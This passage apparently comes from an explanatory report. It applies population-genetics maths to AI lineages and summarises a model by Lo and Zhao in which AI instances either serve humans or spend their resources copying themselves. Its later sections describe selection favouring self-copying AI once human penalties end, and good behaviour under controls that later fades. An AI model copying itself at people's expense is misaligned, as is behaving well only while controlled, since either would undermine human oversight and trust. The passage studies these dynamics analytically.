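If the advantage ends early, the variant loses nearly all of its extra chance of fixation. It is neutral from then on, so its chance of fixation equals its share of the population. A single copy with a 3 per cent advantage has an expected 2.03 carriers after 24 monthly rounds. If the advantage ends then, the variant's overall chance of fixation is about 2 in 100,000, only twice that of a variant that never had an advantage. If the advantage lasts ten years, the chance is 35 in 100,000, compared with 5,800 in 100,000 if it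 is permanent. A surviving lineage that began as a single copy would need an advantage of nearly 60 per cent to reach half the population within 24 rounds.

An advantage may also fluctuate. Smith and colleagues explain that long-run growth then depends on the geometric mean of fitness, which is lower than the ordinary average. If a variant's carriers alternate between leaving 1.3 and 0.75 successors per round, while everyone else leaves 1, their average is 1.025, which looks like a 2.5 per cent advantage. But every two rounds multiply the number of carriers by 1.3 × 0.75, or 0.975, so the variant slowly declines.

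### Growing populations

Any variant is more likely to survive in a growing population, whether or not it has an advantage. If a population grows by 10 per cent a generation, a neutral carrier leaves 1.1 successors on average, and a carrier with a 3 per cent advantage leaves 1.1 × 1.03, or 1.133. With these averages, the equation for early loss gives survival chances of 17.6 per cent for the neutral variant and 22.5 per cent for the advantaged one.

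The better variant is therefore only 1.3 times as likely to survive as the neutral one, but in a constant population of 100,000 it is nearly 6,000 times as likely to take over. An AI lineage's survival during a boom is weak evidence that it is better than its rivals. A rising share of the population is stronger evidence, because a neutral variant that survives its risky early generations then grows only about as fast as everything else.

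Rapid growth also postpones fixation. Once carriers make up nearly the whole population, they leave about 1.1 successors each and their rivals leave about 1.07. The rivals still grow in number even as their share shrinks, so they will not die out until population growth falls below about 3 per cent a generation.

### How fast selection changes AI behaviour

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) analyse a case in which the favoured behaviour changes from one generation to the next. Each AI instance either provides a service to humans, which reduces its normal reproduction by a fraction c, or devotes all its resources to copying itself. In each generation, with probability p, a failure disables every instance. Humans then restore mainly those that provided the service. The inherited trait is the share of a lineage's instances that serve humans.

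If p is 5 per cent, c is 10 per cent, and humans restore only the instances that served them, selection favours a lineage in which a share p/c of instances, or one half, serve humans. A lineage that never serves humans grows 5 per cent faster than this one in every normal generation, but the first failure wipes it out. It has a 36 per cent chance of going 20 generations without a failure, and in that time its size relative to the half-serving lineage grows 2.8-fold. Twenty generations of steady success are therefore weak evidence of a lasting advantage.

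The advantage of serving humans can fade. In this example, it disappears once lineages can restore themselves about 53 per cent as well as humans can restore them. It also depends on people making the effort to reward helpful systems. Like the message format, that habit is worthwhile only if enough people already have it, and it must also bring them some private benefit.

Lo and Zhao prove a lower limit on how long selection takes. If the favoured type starts at a ratio of z to its rival, with z below 1, the expected number of generations until it catches up is at least

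ln(1/z) / (difference in growth rates).

In the example, a lineage with a share of one half grows about 1 per cent faster in the long run than a lineage with a share of one quarter. If the faster lineage starts out a hundredth as common as the slower one, it needs at least 460 generations on average to become as common. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and estimate that each cycle takes three months to a year, so catching up would take at least 115 years.

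They also simulated what happens when humans stop penalising AI systems for serving themselves. In three cases, selection eventually reduced the average share of service to between 20 and 48 per cent. But the average stayed at 87 per cent or more for the first 50 generations, so good behaviour soon after controls end does not reliably show what selection will eventually favour. The median time to come within 5 percentage points of the final level ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations, or 150 to 550 years with three-month cycles.

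These times leave out early loss, because the model treats each lineage as so large that chance differences between its instances average out.
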